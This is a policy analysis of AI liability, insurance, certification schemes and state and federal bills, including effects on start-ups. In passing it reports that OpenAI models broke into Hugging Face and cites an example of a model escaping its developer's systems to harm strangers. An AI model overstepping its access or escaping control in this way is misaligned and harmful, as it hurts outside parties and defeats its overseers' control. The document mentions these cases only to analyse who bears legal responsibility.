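The main objection is that AI disasters may be too unpredictable to insure. A plane crash damages a known area, but an AI catastrophe could spread across the world and cause further disasters. Carpenter and colleagues reply that many of the results, such as power cuts or deaths from disease, would resemble losses insurers already know how to estimate. They also note that in 2001 many people thought terrorism was uninsurable.

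That reply addresses the cost of a disaster but not its probability. In the running example, an insurer could learn from the exercise that the accident would cost $10 billion, but it would also need to know that the probability was 1% a year before it could charge $100 million. The exercise wouldn't show whether the developer had the safeguard either, because the safeguard affects only the accident's probability.

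## Rewards for safety: legal protection, certification and purchasing rules

Liability and insurance make danger expensive for developers, while a reward gives something of value to those that volunteer to meet a safety standard. Developers that don't volunteer are no worse off than before, so the most careless ones can stay out.

Rewards also do less than penalties to discourage risky activity. In the running example, the developer would install the safeguard to get a $20 million tax credit or to avoid a $20 million fine. But even with the safeguard, the model causes $50 million of expected harm a year. If it earned $60 million a year, strict liability would keep it off the market. With the tax credit and no liability, it would go on sale, and strangers would bear $45 million of that harm.

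Someone has to pay for each kind of reward.

| Reward | Who pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Protection from lawsuits | Injured people who can't recover their losses | The 2025 version of California's SB 813 |
| A certificate that buyers trust | Customers, through higher prices | AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents |
| Access to government contracts | Taxpayers, if the safer product costs more | A rule that agencies buy only certified AI |
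| Tax relief or subsidy | Taxpayers | A credit for the $20 million safeguard |

Governments can also offer relief from other rules. In August 2025, OpenAI asked California to treat developers as complying with the state's AI rules if they had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a US federal agency, according to PYMNTS.

### Ball's proposal

The best-developed plan for rewarding developers with legal protection comes from the policy analyst Dean Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Ball was then a fellow at Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored SB 813. His plan has five steps:

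1. A legislature creates a government commission, which licenses private certifiers that have technical and legal expertise and are independent of the AI industry.
2. A developer chooses a certifier, meets its published standards for safety and security, and undergoes an audit every year.
3. In return, nobody can sue the developer in tort for harm that other people cause by misusing its models.
4. The developer loses this protection if it is reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The certifier can also withdraw it if the developer stops meeting the standards.
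5. The commission audits the certifiers too, and can revoke the licence of one that behaves negligently, for example by ignoring its clients' violations. Every developer that relied on that certifier then loses its protection.

Under Ball's plan, a certified developer could still face claims under civil rights and consumer protection laws, and tort claims over its own use of its models. His example of such use is a model that escapes from the developer's systems and harms strangers. The Hugging Face break-in was an accident of roughly this kind, so the plan would probably not have shielded OpenAI. It would shield a certified developer whose customer used a model to hack a hospital.

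Ball compares AI to the telephone network and the electricity grid. Victims of telephone fraud can't sue the phone company, and he thinks a developer can't reasonably be responsible for everything people do with a technology as general as intelligence. He also expects plaintiffs to sue whoever has the most money. He thinks that if someone caused harm with Manus, a Chinese agent that used models from Alibaba and Anthropic, Anthropic would be the easiest company to sue, whatever its share of the blame.

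The comparison with telephones supports a stricter policy than the one Ball proposes. He acknowledges that many of the industries with this protection are among the most heavily regulated in America. Under his plan, an AI developer could decline certification. Ball also criticises lawsuits as a way to compensate victims, because only about half the money reaches them, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal programme for vaccine injuries. But that programme pays victims who would otherwise have sued. Ball's plan has no such fund, so someone harmed by a customer's misuse could recover only from the customer.

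### How SB 813 lost its shield

State Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 began in 2025 as a broader version of the same idea. California's attorney general would have designated private certifiers, and certification would have been a complete defence against claims for injury or property damage unless the misconduct was intentional. Unlike Ball's plan, the bill covered accidents as well as misuse and protected grossly negligent developers.

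The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for legislators, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), described the result as near-total immunity. In its example, a company notices serious safety problems with the certified AI in its self-driving cars but deploys the cars anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not sue the company or the AI's developer. The analysis warned that deployers would have a reason not to look for dangers, since knowing about them might make the misconduct look intentional.

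Consumer lawyers and children's advocates opposed the bill because of the immunity. Industry groups also opposed it, despite the immunity. The California Chamber of Commerce found terms such as "heightened care" too vague, and TechNet, a technology trade group, wanted the state to use established standards bodies instead. Both objected that AI companies would have too little say. They may have thought the immunity was worth little, or feared that a voluntary standard would become compulsory in practice. The free-market Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* cautioned legislators against creating expectations too early about what the rules should be and who should certify companies.

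Fathom had an interest in the bill. It told the committee that it was one of only a few organisations qualified to be certifiers. Fathom says it takes no donations from corporations, including AI developers.

In April 2025, McNerney agreed to replace the immunity with a presumption that a certified developer had taken due care, which victims could rebut with evidence. Since victims normally have to prove negligence anyway, the presumption might have changed few cases.

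By July 2026, the bill no longer included even the presumption. It now proposed a state commission to write standards for AI auditors, and the consumer groups no longer appeared among its opponents. TechNet still opposed the bill, arguing that it would add to a patchwork of state rules, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). The Chamber of Commerce doubted that seven commissioners could understand every industry that uses AI, and asked whether their standards would be advisory or work as regulation.

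Legislators then dropped the commission as well. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 9 September 2026. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set up a system for designating "independent verification organisations", or verifiers. No developer has to use one. In a lawsuit over harm from AI, an audit that follows the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The Consumer Attorneys of California had argued in 2025 that courts could already take compliance with good standards into account, so the final law mainly gives a developer a credential and adds little legal protection.

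OpenAI endorsed the bill on the day Newsom signed it. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) wrote on the company's behalf that it would prefer Congress to require independent assessments nationally. He added that the recent jump in AI capabilities had led OpenAI to reconsider some bills it had not previously endorsed.

### Similar laws elsewhere

Connecticut enacted a pilot programme in May, before SB 813, which the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney calls the first law of its kind in the nation. Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026), the state can approve up to five verifiers between July 2027 and June 2030. A developer can use its verification as evidence when a private party sues over injury or property damage, but only if the case concerns a risk that the state approved the verifier to assess. It can't use the evidence against the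 attorney general or a state agency. It also loses the benefit if it was reckless, misled the verifier or failed to make a correction the verifier required. CBIA, the state's main business association, listed the pilot among its concerns in *Sweeping AI, Online Safety Bill Impacts All Industries*.

Virginia has so far only ordered a study of the idea, in a law that Fathom (2026) welcomed in April. Legislators in Ohio and Minnesota have proposed their own versions.

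The federal FRONTIER Act would require large AI developers to hire licensed verifiers without rewarding them for it. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the requirement would apply to developers that had more than $5 billion in revenue and had spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day, and the summary mentions no protection from lawsuits for developers that comply. This is direct regulation, like the compulsory audits in Illinois. The bill was still in committee in early September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. It would stop states from imposing new verification duties on frontier developers, but SB 813 might survive because it is voluntary.

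### What protection does to deterrence

Legal protection has to be valuable enough to attract developers, but the more liability it removes, the less reason they have to prevent accidents. The running example shows how hard it is to attract developers and still leave them enough reason to be careful.

Suppose a customer's misuse causes the $10 billion accident. The developer bears $1 billion through lost business, and strangers lose the other $9 billion. Without a certificate, the developer would have to compensate them in full. It would therefore buy the safeguard, and its total expected cost would be $70 million a year: $20 million for the safeguard and $50 million for the remaining risk.

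The table shows what happens under different forms of protection if the certifier's standard doesn't require the safeguard. It assumes that the developer can pay any damages and that courts can't tell whether the developer had the safeguard.

| Protection | Yearly saving from the safeguard | Does the developer buy it? | Yearly value of the certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50 million | Yes | Nothing |
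| Damages capped at $5 billion | $30 million | Yes | $20 million |
| Presumption of due care; victims win half the time | $27.5 million | Yes | $22.5 million |
| Presumption of due care; victims win a quarter of the time | $16.25 million | No | $37.5 million |
| Damages capped at $1 billion | $10 million | No | $50 million |
| Full immunity | $5 million | No | $60 million |

If certification costs $25 million a year, the developer will seek it only under the last three forms of protection. Under all three, the developer stops buying the safeguard, and the expected harm doubles to $100 million a year.

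A presumption does less damage if courts can recognise carelessness, because victims could then defeat it by showing that the developer had left out an obvious safeguard. The developer would therefore still buy the safeguard. A cap doesn't have this advantage, because it limits what a careless developer owes even when victims can prove their whole case.

Even full immunity can work if the certifier requires the safeguard. The developer would then bear $25 million a year in total, $45 million less than without a certificate. But the certifier, like a regulator, has to know that the safeguard exists and is worth its price. Weil objects that a shield replaces a developer's broad incentive to reduce risk with a narrow one to do whatever earns the shield. A developer whose engineers thought of a better safeguard the day after certification would have little financial reason to use it.

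Ball suggests limiting the protection to smaller accidents, such as those causing less than $500 million in property damage. Above that amount, the developer would get only a presumption of reasonable care, or no protection. With no protection above the limit, a developer that could pay for the $10 billion accident would still buy the safeguard. The Illinois shield bill did the opposite by protecting developers only from claims over the largest accidents. A limit would create new disputes, though, and Ball notes that a neutral party would have to estimate the damage before any lawsuit.

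Legal protection is also a weak reward for a developer that couldn't pay the damages it owed. If the developer in the example were worth $2 billion, full immunity would save it only $10 million a year, because bankruptcy already protects it from most of the damages. Anthropic, which could afford to pay for many accidents, has rejected safe harbours in its own proposals.

### Whether developers should choose their certifiers

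Under both Ball's plan and the California law, developers can choose and pay the organisations that certify them. Ball expects competition between certifiers to keep costs down and produce better methods, including new ways to monitor AI with AI. Weil and the California Senate Judiciary Committee expect that competition to reward lenient certifiers.

Ball's main safeguard is the threat of losing a licence. Suppose a certifier has five clients that each pay it $4 million a year, and an accident would make it lose its licence and five years of fees, worth $100 million. If it insists on the $20 million safeguard, one client will leave for a more lenient rival. If it gives in, the chance of an accident rises by half a percentage point. Its expected loss from giving in is only $500,000 a year, compared with $4 million a year from losing the client, so it gives in.

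Revocation would also strip protection from the certifier's other clients, so careful developers have a reason to avoid a lax certifier. Ball admits that revocation is a blunt instrument. A government might hesitate to use it against a certifier that had approved most of the industry, since doing so would expose all those developers to lawsuits. Developers might also expect to find a new certifier quickly, which would give them less reason to avoid a lax one.

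Weil's deeper objection is that governments use private certifiers because they lack expertise, but would need much of that same expertise to catch lenient certifiers. This is partly right, but an agency needs far fewer experts to recheck a few audits than to carry them all out. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let a federal official order a new assessment to reproduce or validate a verifier's findings.

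Assigning certifiers at random would stop developers from shopping for a lenient one. The best evidence for this comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution. Because the experiment combined several changes, it doesn't show how much random assignment would achieve alone. An AI system is also harder to recheck than a factory's emissions. Random assignment would remove much of the competition that Ball wants, and it may achieve little if only a few organisations are qualified to certify.

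Under pooled funding, developers would pay into a common fund, so no certifier would rely on a single client's fees. Anthropic's June 2026 framework suggested either this or government funding. A pool makes it harder for one developer to punish a strict certifier, but the industry as a whole could still press for a smaller budget. If developers still chose their certifiers, a strict certifier could also lose work.

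California's law is more modest. A verifier may accept market-rate fees from the company it assesses, but payment can't depend on the result. A developer that dislikes the result can still hire a different verifier the next year.

Evaluators can depend on developers for computing as well as fees. When the evaluator METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in, it used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*. The model it used came from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack. An investigator without those credits might have had to do less, though this doesn't show that METR was lenient. A common fund could pay for both computing and staff.

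### Certificates and purchasing rules

A certificate can be valuable even if it offers no protection in court. Ball thinks its effect on a developer's reputation could matter more than an ordinary government fine, because businesses want reassurance before they let AI do large amounts of work. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told CIO Dive that third-party audits could increase trust in AI and work best when systems are checked against a defined set of expectations.

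AIUC-1, the standard that AIUC's insurance customers must meet, is meant to supply those expectations for AI agents. Linking the certificate to insurance partly answers the conflict-of-interest objection, because a lenient standard would lead to more claims on AIUC's policies. But AIUC also gains business when more companies seek certification, and its $50 million limit means insurers would lose relatively little from a very large accident.

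Private buyers mostly want a certificate that covers their own losses, not harm to strangers. Government buyers can ask for more because they are supposed to act for the public. In *AI Governance through Markets* (2025), Tomei, Jain and Franklin list procurement alongside insurance, auditing and investors' due diligence as ways for markets to encourage safer AI. They argue that standardised disclosures would help buyers and investors treat AI risk as a financial risk, but they don't claim that market forces alone can protect society.

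In the running example, suppose the developer faces no liability, so the safeguard saves it only $5 million a year. The developer would install the safeguard to win a government contract that required it if the contract brought in more than $15 million a year in profit. The contract wouldn't reduce anyone's right to sue, but it wouldn't affect a developer that didn't want government business.

Connecticut's new law has a purchasing rule, but it regulates state agencies rather than rewarding certified developers. Since October 2026, agencies may buy AI only if they will use it in line with state standards. They must also assess its likely impact and publish the assessment at least 60 days before they start using it. Developers that make these requirements easy to meet have an advantage. California's SB 813 doesn't link verification to state contracts, and it requires the state to announce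 that its verification criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system.

None of the supporters of certification discussed here cites evidence that certified AI products cause less harm than uncertified ones. Even if they did, the certificate might not be the reason, because careful companies may be more likely to apply. Certification can also attract less trustworthy companies. Edelman (2011) found that websites displaying a privacy certificate from the company TRUSTe were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one, possibly because dubious companies had the most to gain from looking respectable.

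Connecticut's pilot could provide some evidence, because verifiers must propose measurable targets and share data with the state. But the state has to evaluate the programme by the end of 2028, 18 months after it starts. If 100 models each had a 1% chance of a serious accident per year without verification, the state would expect 1.5 accidents in that time, or 0.75 if verification halved the risk. That difference is too small to distinguish from chance.

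## How liability and insurance rules fall on small AI firms

A frontier developer with billions in revenue can pay for audits, insurance and lawyers. Start-ups, their investors and the developers of open models say that smaller companies often can't, so rules meant to make AI safer could leave the market to a few large companies.

### What the critics object to

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which invests in AI start-ups, makes this case most fully in *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI*. It warns of a "liability cartel", a small group of established companies that can afford many lawsuits. It says audits, impact assessments and compulsory disclosures take money and staff that start-ups don't have. It also expects developers who are liable for their users' crimes to restrict their products so heavily that they become worse for everyone.

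The firm says its funds last 10 to 20 years, so it would lose money if unsafe practices turned the public against AI. That gives it a reason to care about safety, but it also profits when the companies it owns avoid legal costs.

a16z doesn't ask for immunity. It wants people who use AI to break the law to be liable, and enforcement agencies to have more money and expertise. But it would have courts presume that the user, rather than the developer, is responsible for what a prompted model produces. It also suggests caps on damages, a deadline for claims that runs from a product's release, and giving some cases to government lawyers instead of private ones. These changes would reduce what some developers could owe today, so a16z is asking for more than leaving the law alone.

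Other groups made similar objections to California's SB 1047 in 2024. Y Combinator, which funds and advises young companies, wrote in a letter signed by about 140 start-ups that responsibility for misuse belongs "with those who abuse these tools, not with the developers who create them", according to Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill*. The letter also said developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reports that Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, called that claim "categorically false".

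The National Venture Capital Association objected in its *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024) to "exposing developers to significant liability risks if their models are misused". The AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI development, called the bill's requirements "technically infeasible" in *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*.

Engine (2024), a policy group for start-ups, warned of "regulatory moats" that would protect established companies. Most AI start-ups build on models from larger developers, and Engine has since argued in *AI policy impacts startup competitiveness* that those developers could pass the cost of audits and liability on to the start-ups, or release fewer models. This argument applies even if a law exempts every small firm.

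Insurance comes up much less in these statements than lawsuits and audits do. a16z mentions it mainly as a cost that would fall if damages were capped.

### Fixed costs

An audit may cost a small company nearly as much as a large one. A $500,000 audit would take 10% of the annual revenue of a company that earns $5 million a year, but 0.01% for one that earns $5 billion. A company with few customers, however, usually has fewer chances to hurt anyone and so to owe damages. The objection that fixed costs fall hardest on small companies is therefore stronger against compulsory audits, or insurance that requires them, than against liability itself.

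A start-up can have more money than its revenue suggests. In a16z's *What Counts as an AI Startup?*, partner Guido Appenzeller describes companies of seven people, most with computer science doctorates, for whom writing an impact report would be a major distraction. But he also says that some tiny teams raise more than $100 million. The audit would cost less than 0.5% of that, so those teams lack time and legal knowledge more than money.

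The average start-up at the seed stage, the earliest round of outside investment, has only about $655,000 a year to work with, according to Engine's *Startups and AI policy*. The audit would take about three quarters of that. But a company that size can't train a frontier model, so a law aimed at frontier developers wouldn't require it to have one.

Estimates of what real AI rules cost vary widely. Rinehart (2025), writing for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, collected official US estimates in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites academic estimates for the European Union's AI Act.

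| Rule | Estimated cost to one company | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| California's privacy risk assessments | 120 hours, or $6,768, in the first year | Economists' interviews with industry |
| California's rules on automated decisions | 240 to 360 hours, or $21,874 to $32,810, in the first year | The same economists' judgement |
| Proposed federal reporting on advanced AI | 333 hours a year | A Commerce Department total, divided among 15 companies |
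| EU AI Act | Up to €400,000 for some types of AI system | Academic estimate |

These figures are all estimates, not records of what companies spent. Rinehart notes that a small business might have to hire a consultant, which would raise the cost of the Californian risk assessment to $17,760. He suspects that official estimates are too low, partly because he asked three chatbots and most of their answers were higher. But their answers varied too widely to give his suspicion much support. Claude and Grok estimated 400 to 580 hours for the first year of risk assessments, while ChatGPT estimated 90 to 250. Rinehart also cites a government review that found both large overestimates and large underestimates.

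*Compliance Costs of AI Technology Commercialization* (2023) draws on experience of putting an AI product into use, and explains why good data on compliance costs are scarce. When engineers answer regulators' questions instead of developing the product, the company still records their pay as research and development, so its accounts understate what the rules cost. According to the paper, it is infeasible even to estimate a range for these costs in advance.

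None of these works measures what a sample of AI start-ups has spent because of a liability, insurance or audit rule. Ramaswamy and Perault, two a16z staff members, concede in *The Evidence Gap* (2026) that judges almost never have the data to weigh the costs and benefits of state AI laws. This lack of data also weakens a16z's own claims that those costs are ruinous.

### Insurance that is dearer or unavailable

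Insurers have fixed costs too. Suppose a thorough assessment of a company's AI systems costs an insurer $50,000. That adds 50% to a $100,000 premium but only 0.5% to a $10 million one. The insurer will probably skip the assessment for the smaller customer and charge it the average price for its industry. A careful start-up would then pay as much as a careless one, and the insurance would give neither a reason to improve.

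Large companies can also save money by covering their own losses instead of paying for an insurer's overheads. Insurers typically aim to pay out only about half of their premiums in claims. A start-up that could go bankrupt after one bad year has to pay the insurer's price or take the risk.

Some start-ups may not get cover at all. Gardner and Rubin, in *A Guide to AI Risk Management and Insurance for Modern Companies*, warn that insurers may charge more or refuse a policy if a company hasn't documented its safeguards. The lawyers, whose firm advises start-ups, add that companies usually have little chance of negotiating clearer terms until they reach their Series B, typically the third major round of investment. Their guide lists factors that affect premiums, such as revenue, industry and past claims, but gives no prices. Without prices from a range of companies, it is hard to say how much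 more small firms pay for the same cover.

The main proposals for compulsory insurance would not apply to most small AI firms, because Weil and Trout both aim them at frontier developers. A start-up is more likely to need a policy because a customer demands one than because the law requires it.

### Legal costs for firms that win

A company that has done nothing wrong can still lose a lot of money in an American lawsuit, because each side normally pays its own lawyers. For its *Primer* on Section 230, Engine asked lawyers what it costs to defend against claims over what a website's users post. Section 230 is the law that protects websites from most of these claims. The table compares the lawyers' answers with the seed-stage budget of $655,000.

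| Stage | Typical cost | Share of the yearly budget |
|---|---|---|
| Answering a threatening letter | Up to $3,000 or more | About 0.5% |
| Asking the court to dismiss the case | $15,000 to $80,000 | 2% to 12% |
| Continuing through discovery, when both sides exchange evidence | $100,000 to $500,000 or more | 15% to 76% or more |

These are the best cost figures available for this debate, but they come from interviews, and most of the lawyers could only guess at the cost of the later stages. They also concern users' posts rather than AI. An AI company could face higher costs because Section 230, which websites can often use to end a case early, might not cover a model's output.

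Legal costs can make weak claims profitable. Suppose a plaintiff has a 10% chance of winning $200,000 from a start-up, so the claim is worth $20,000 on average. Defending it through discovery would cost $100,000, so the start-up would be better off settling for any amount below $120,000, even though it would probably win. If careful companies have to pay such settlements too, liability penalizes companies for being sued, whether or not they were dangerous.

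a16z's presumption that users are responsible would let developers end many of these cases early. It would also end some good claims, because the evidence that a developer was careless is often in the developer's own files, which a plaintiff can't see before discovery. Making the losing side pay the winner's lawyers in frivolous cases, which a16z also suggests, would be better targeted. A start-up with a strong defence could afford to fight, and a careless one would still owe full damages. But some people with good claims might not dare to sue if they risked paying a company's lawyers.

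Another a16z proposal is several liability, under which each company that contributes to an accident pays only for its own share of the harm. Suppose a court finds a start-up 10% responsible for a $10 million loss, and the company responsible for the other 90% is bankrupt. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the whole $10 million from the start-up. Under several liability, the start-up owes $1 million and the victim loses the other $9 million.

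### Contracts that leave start-ups with the risk

A start-up that builds on a large developer's model often has little bargaining power with that developer or with its own customers. Fenwick's *Indemnifying for AI Output*, a law firm's advice to AI companies, says that large businesses now commonly ask AI vendors to pay for claims over what their products write or do. Gardner and Rubin warn that broadly worded promises can turn vendors into "insurers of downstream use".

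Suppose a start-up pays $100,000 a year for access to a model and sells a product built on it to a bank for $300,000. The model makes a mistake that leads to $2 million of claims against the bank. If the start-up has promised to cover all such claims, it owes $2 million. If the model's developer limits its liability to a year's fees, as OpenAI's standard business terms do, the start-up can recover at most $100,000 from the developer.

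Fenwick recommends that start-ups limit these promises to the fees in the contract, or a reasonable multiple of them, and exclude claims caused by the customer's misuse. With a limit of one year's fees, the start-up in the example would owe $300,000. The firm adds that an unlimited promise can make a company harder to insure and can worry its next investors.

All of this happens under existing law, so it's also a problem with the free-market approach. A law that made the model's developer liable could help the start-up, provided the developer couldn't use its contracts to shift the cost back. SB 1047 would have voided such contract terms. Engine may be right that large developers would raise their prices in response, but start-ups could budget for a higher price more easily than for an unexpected $2 million bill.

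### Open models and later use

The developer of a closed model can monitor its use, block an account or withdraw the model, but the developer of an open model loses these powers over any copy that someone has downloaded. It may also have no contract with the user and no income from the model to pay for insurance. Opponents of SB 1047 told Fortune (2024) that developers feared being liable for how customers deployed or modified their models. Appenzeller says this fear has already slowed the release of open models in the United States, though he offers no data, and companies may have had other reasons to keep their models closed.

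The developer of an open model does decide whether to release it, and can test beforehand whether it helps with cyberattacks and how easily someone could remove its safeguards. If users were responsible for everything that happened after release, the developer would have no financial reason to run those tests. a16z would make an exception where responsibility clearly lies with the developer, but its example is a product intentionally designed for wrongdoing. A developer that never ran the tests could probably still rely on the presumption that users are responsible.

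The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), doesn't apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Legislators wanted to avoid hampering innovation and research, according to EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*. The exemption protects a volunteer who publishes a model, but a start-up that builds the model into a paid product is liable for defects in the model as well as in its own work. If the start-up has to pay compensation, it can't use the directive to recover the money from the volunteer.

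### Whether large laboratories want rules that shut out rivals

David Sacks accuses Dario Amodei of "regulatory capture", meaning that he uses fear of AI to obtain rules that only Anthropic could easily follow (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). The technology adviser Eric Miller similarly argues in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026) that only rich companies could afford the independent tests Amodei wants, and that a ten-person start-up couldn't cope with complex rules.

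Good evidence for this claim would include large developers opposing exemptions for small ones, internal documents about the effect on competitors, or small rivals closing after a law took effect. Sacks and Miller offer none of these. Miller's best evidence is Amodei's statement to the Senate that open models were "going down a very dangerous path". Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it would gain if the law restricted free alternatives. But Amodei now says he wants rules that leave room for open models.

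Miller's start-up would be exempt from the rules Anthropic proposed the month before his article, because they apply only to companies with very large AI revenue or research budgets. Amodei says Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow frontier developers and favour smaller competitors. He has an interest in saying so, but anyone can check the exemptions in the proposal.

Big Tech's response to SB 1047 also counts against the claim. Google and Meta opposed the bill alongside Y Combinator and more than 130 start-up founders, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). Transformer found that no Big Tech company had publicly supported it. If these companies had expected the bill to remove their competitors, they would have had a reason to back it. Their opposition doesn't prove that the bill would have been harmless to start-ups,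 though, because it could have hurt both.

Trade groups also disagreed about which companies the bill favoured. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* criticised the bill for treating new frontier models more strictly than "derivative" models built from existing ones, and said large companies preferred derivative models. Appenzeller says the average a16z portfolio start-up that develops its own model builds it from an existing one. If he is right, the stricter rules would have fallen mainly on large developers.

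There is better evidence that large companies have sought protection from liability. The Illinois bill that OpenAI supported in April 2026 would have shielded only the developers of very large models. A smaller developer whose model caused the same accident could still have been sued for all the harm. Anthropic's framework includes neither strict liability nor compulsory insurance, so the claim of regulatory capture applies mainly to its proposals for tests and audits.

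A rule can also shut out small firms even when its supporters are sincere. Kahn argues that safety rules needn't shut them out, noting that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite food regulations that large chains probably find easier to follow. But a restaurant costs far less to start than a frontier developer, so there may be few new competitors in frontier AI with or without regulation.

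### Size thresholds

Legislators usually respond to these objections by exempting small companies. The table compares the limits in Anthropic's June 2026 framework with those in *California SB 53* (2025).

| | Anthropic's framework | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| **Computing used to train a model** | More than 10^25 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| **Size of company** | More than $500 million a year in AI revenue, or more than $1 billion a year in AI research spending | More than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, including affiliates |
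| **Companies above the computing limit but below the size limit** | Exempt | Basic transparency reports, incident reports and a ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk |

Anthropic's computing limit is ten times lower, but a company must also meet one of the financial tests before any duty applies. Anthropic cited SB 53's exemption for smaller companies as one reason it endorsed the law. But Kevin Frazier, a law scholar, notes that start-ups dispute that such exemptions free them from higher costs (Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*).

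a16z prefers limits based on revenue alone. Appenzeller and Perault (2025), in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, argue that nobody can say what a model cost when several companies built it in turn. They estimate that the last training run for one DeepSeek model, which started from an open model by Meta, cost less than $1,000, while all the research behind it cost the two companies nearly $1 billion. SB 53 appears to avoid this problem for its computing limit. A company counts as a frontier developer only if it uses, or intends to use, that much computing itself, so a start-up that makes small changes to someone else's frontier model shouldn't qualify.

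The right revenue limit is harder to agree on. Appenzeller and Perault think a Colorado proposal with a $5 million limit would cover many start-ups, while a Texas proposal with a $100 billion limit would still separate small companies from large ones. But Kahn reports that Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August 2026, so the Texas limit would have exempted one of the leading frontier developers.

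### What thresholds leave unsolved

Appenzeller calls any fixed computing limit "a time bomb", because AI chips became about 1,000 times faster in ten years. As computing gets cheaper, small companies will be able to afford training runs above the limit. But better training methods let developers build equally capable models with less computing. If the amount needed halved every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 10^25 in a little over three years. A fixed limit could therefore burden harmless small developers and fail to cover dangerous ones.

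Anthropic accepts that dangerous models may in time need less computing power, and suggests that a threshold based on what a model can do may eventually make sense. SB 53 states that models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in future, and requires a state agency to recommend by January 2027, and annually after that, whether to update the law's definitions. A revenue threshold can't solve the problem of dangerous models from smaller companies, because a company can train one before it has sold anything.

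Some companies also grow past the limit quickly. a16z describes one with few employees that reached $500 million in annualized revenue in about 15 months. Such a company would have some warning, because SB 53 counts only revenue from the previous calendar year. The $500,000 audit would cost 0.1% of its revenue, but it might still have to hire its first compliance staff at short notice.

Crossing the limit would matter much more if strict liability began there. Suppose the developer in the running example bears a tenth of the harm below the limit and all of it above. Below the limit, it skips the safeguard and expects to lose $10 million a year. Above the limit, it buys the safeguard and still expects to lose $70 million a year, of which $20 million is the cost of the safeguard and $50 million is the remaining risk. A developer close to the limit would have a strong reason to delay its growth.

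Exemptions from frontier AI laws, even with higher thresholds, also don't protect small deployers from ordinary lawsuits. If a ten-person company sells a hiring tool that discriminates, an applicant may be able to sue it under existing law, however little computing power it used. Most AI start-ups are in this position, since they build on other companies' models.

### Europe's provision for small software suppliers

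The European Union's directive gives some small software companies limited protection. Suppose a start-up with 20 employees supplies speech-recognition software to a large maker of medical devices. The software misunderstands an instruction, a patient is injured, and the device maker pays €3 million in compensation. Normally the device maker could try to recover the money from the start-up.

Under Article 12, the device maker can't recover the money from the software supplier if two conditions hold. First, the supplier must have been a micro or small enterprise when it put the software on the market. EU law defines this as having fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in turnover or assets, including those of partner and linked companies, so a large group can't qualify by using a tiny subsidiary. Second, the device maker must have agreed in the contract to waive that right.

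The second condition makes the protection fairly weak, because a large manufacturer has little reason to agree unless it badly wants the software. The provision also doesn't affect victims' rights, so the patient could still sue the start-up directly for the full €3 million, and no contract could prevent that. The provision doesn't help a start-up that sells its own product built on a large developer's model, because the start-up is then the manufacturer.

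### Insurance as a way to win customers

Insurance can also help a small company compete. In 2023, large AI vendors began promising to cover copyright claims against their customers, but the same promise from an unknown start-up is worth little if the start-up lacks the money to pay. Trout, Dattani and Kvist say in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* that smaller vendors have bought insurance to make similar promises credible. A vendor needs this insurance to win large customers, and must adopt the insurer's safeguards to get it.

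All three authors work for or with AIUC, which sells this kind of insurance. *Can Insurance Help AI Startups Grow?* (Konrad, 2025) reports that some start-up founders were optimistic when AIUC launched, while others feared a "new racket" that start-ups would have to pay for.

Both reactions could be right at different times. Suppose a certificate and policy cost $100,000 a year and bring a start-up one extra contract with a profit of $300,000. The first few start-ups to buy them gain $200,000 each. Once every competitor has them, they no longer bring in extra business, but a start-up without them may lose existing customers. Customers still benefit if the safeguards work. Trout and colleagues don't report how many contracts insured vendors have won, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

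### Small firms as victims and as dangers

Start-ups can also be the ones suing. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a much smaller company. Strict liability would help a small victim, which wouldn't have to pay lawyers and experts to prove that the developer had been careless. Several of a16z's proposals would hurt the same victim. A cap on damages could leave it with part of the loss, and if only government lawyers could sue, it would have to persuade them to act.

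A small company can also cause a catastrophe, and it would be the least able to pay for the damage. If the developer in the running example were worth only $20 million, liability would hardly affect its decision about the safeguard, with or without an exemption.

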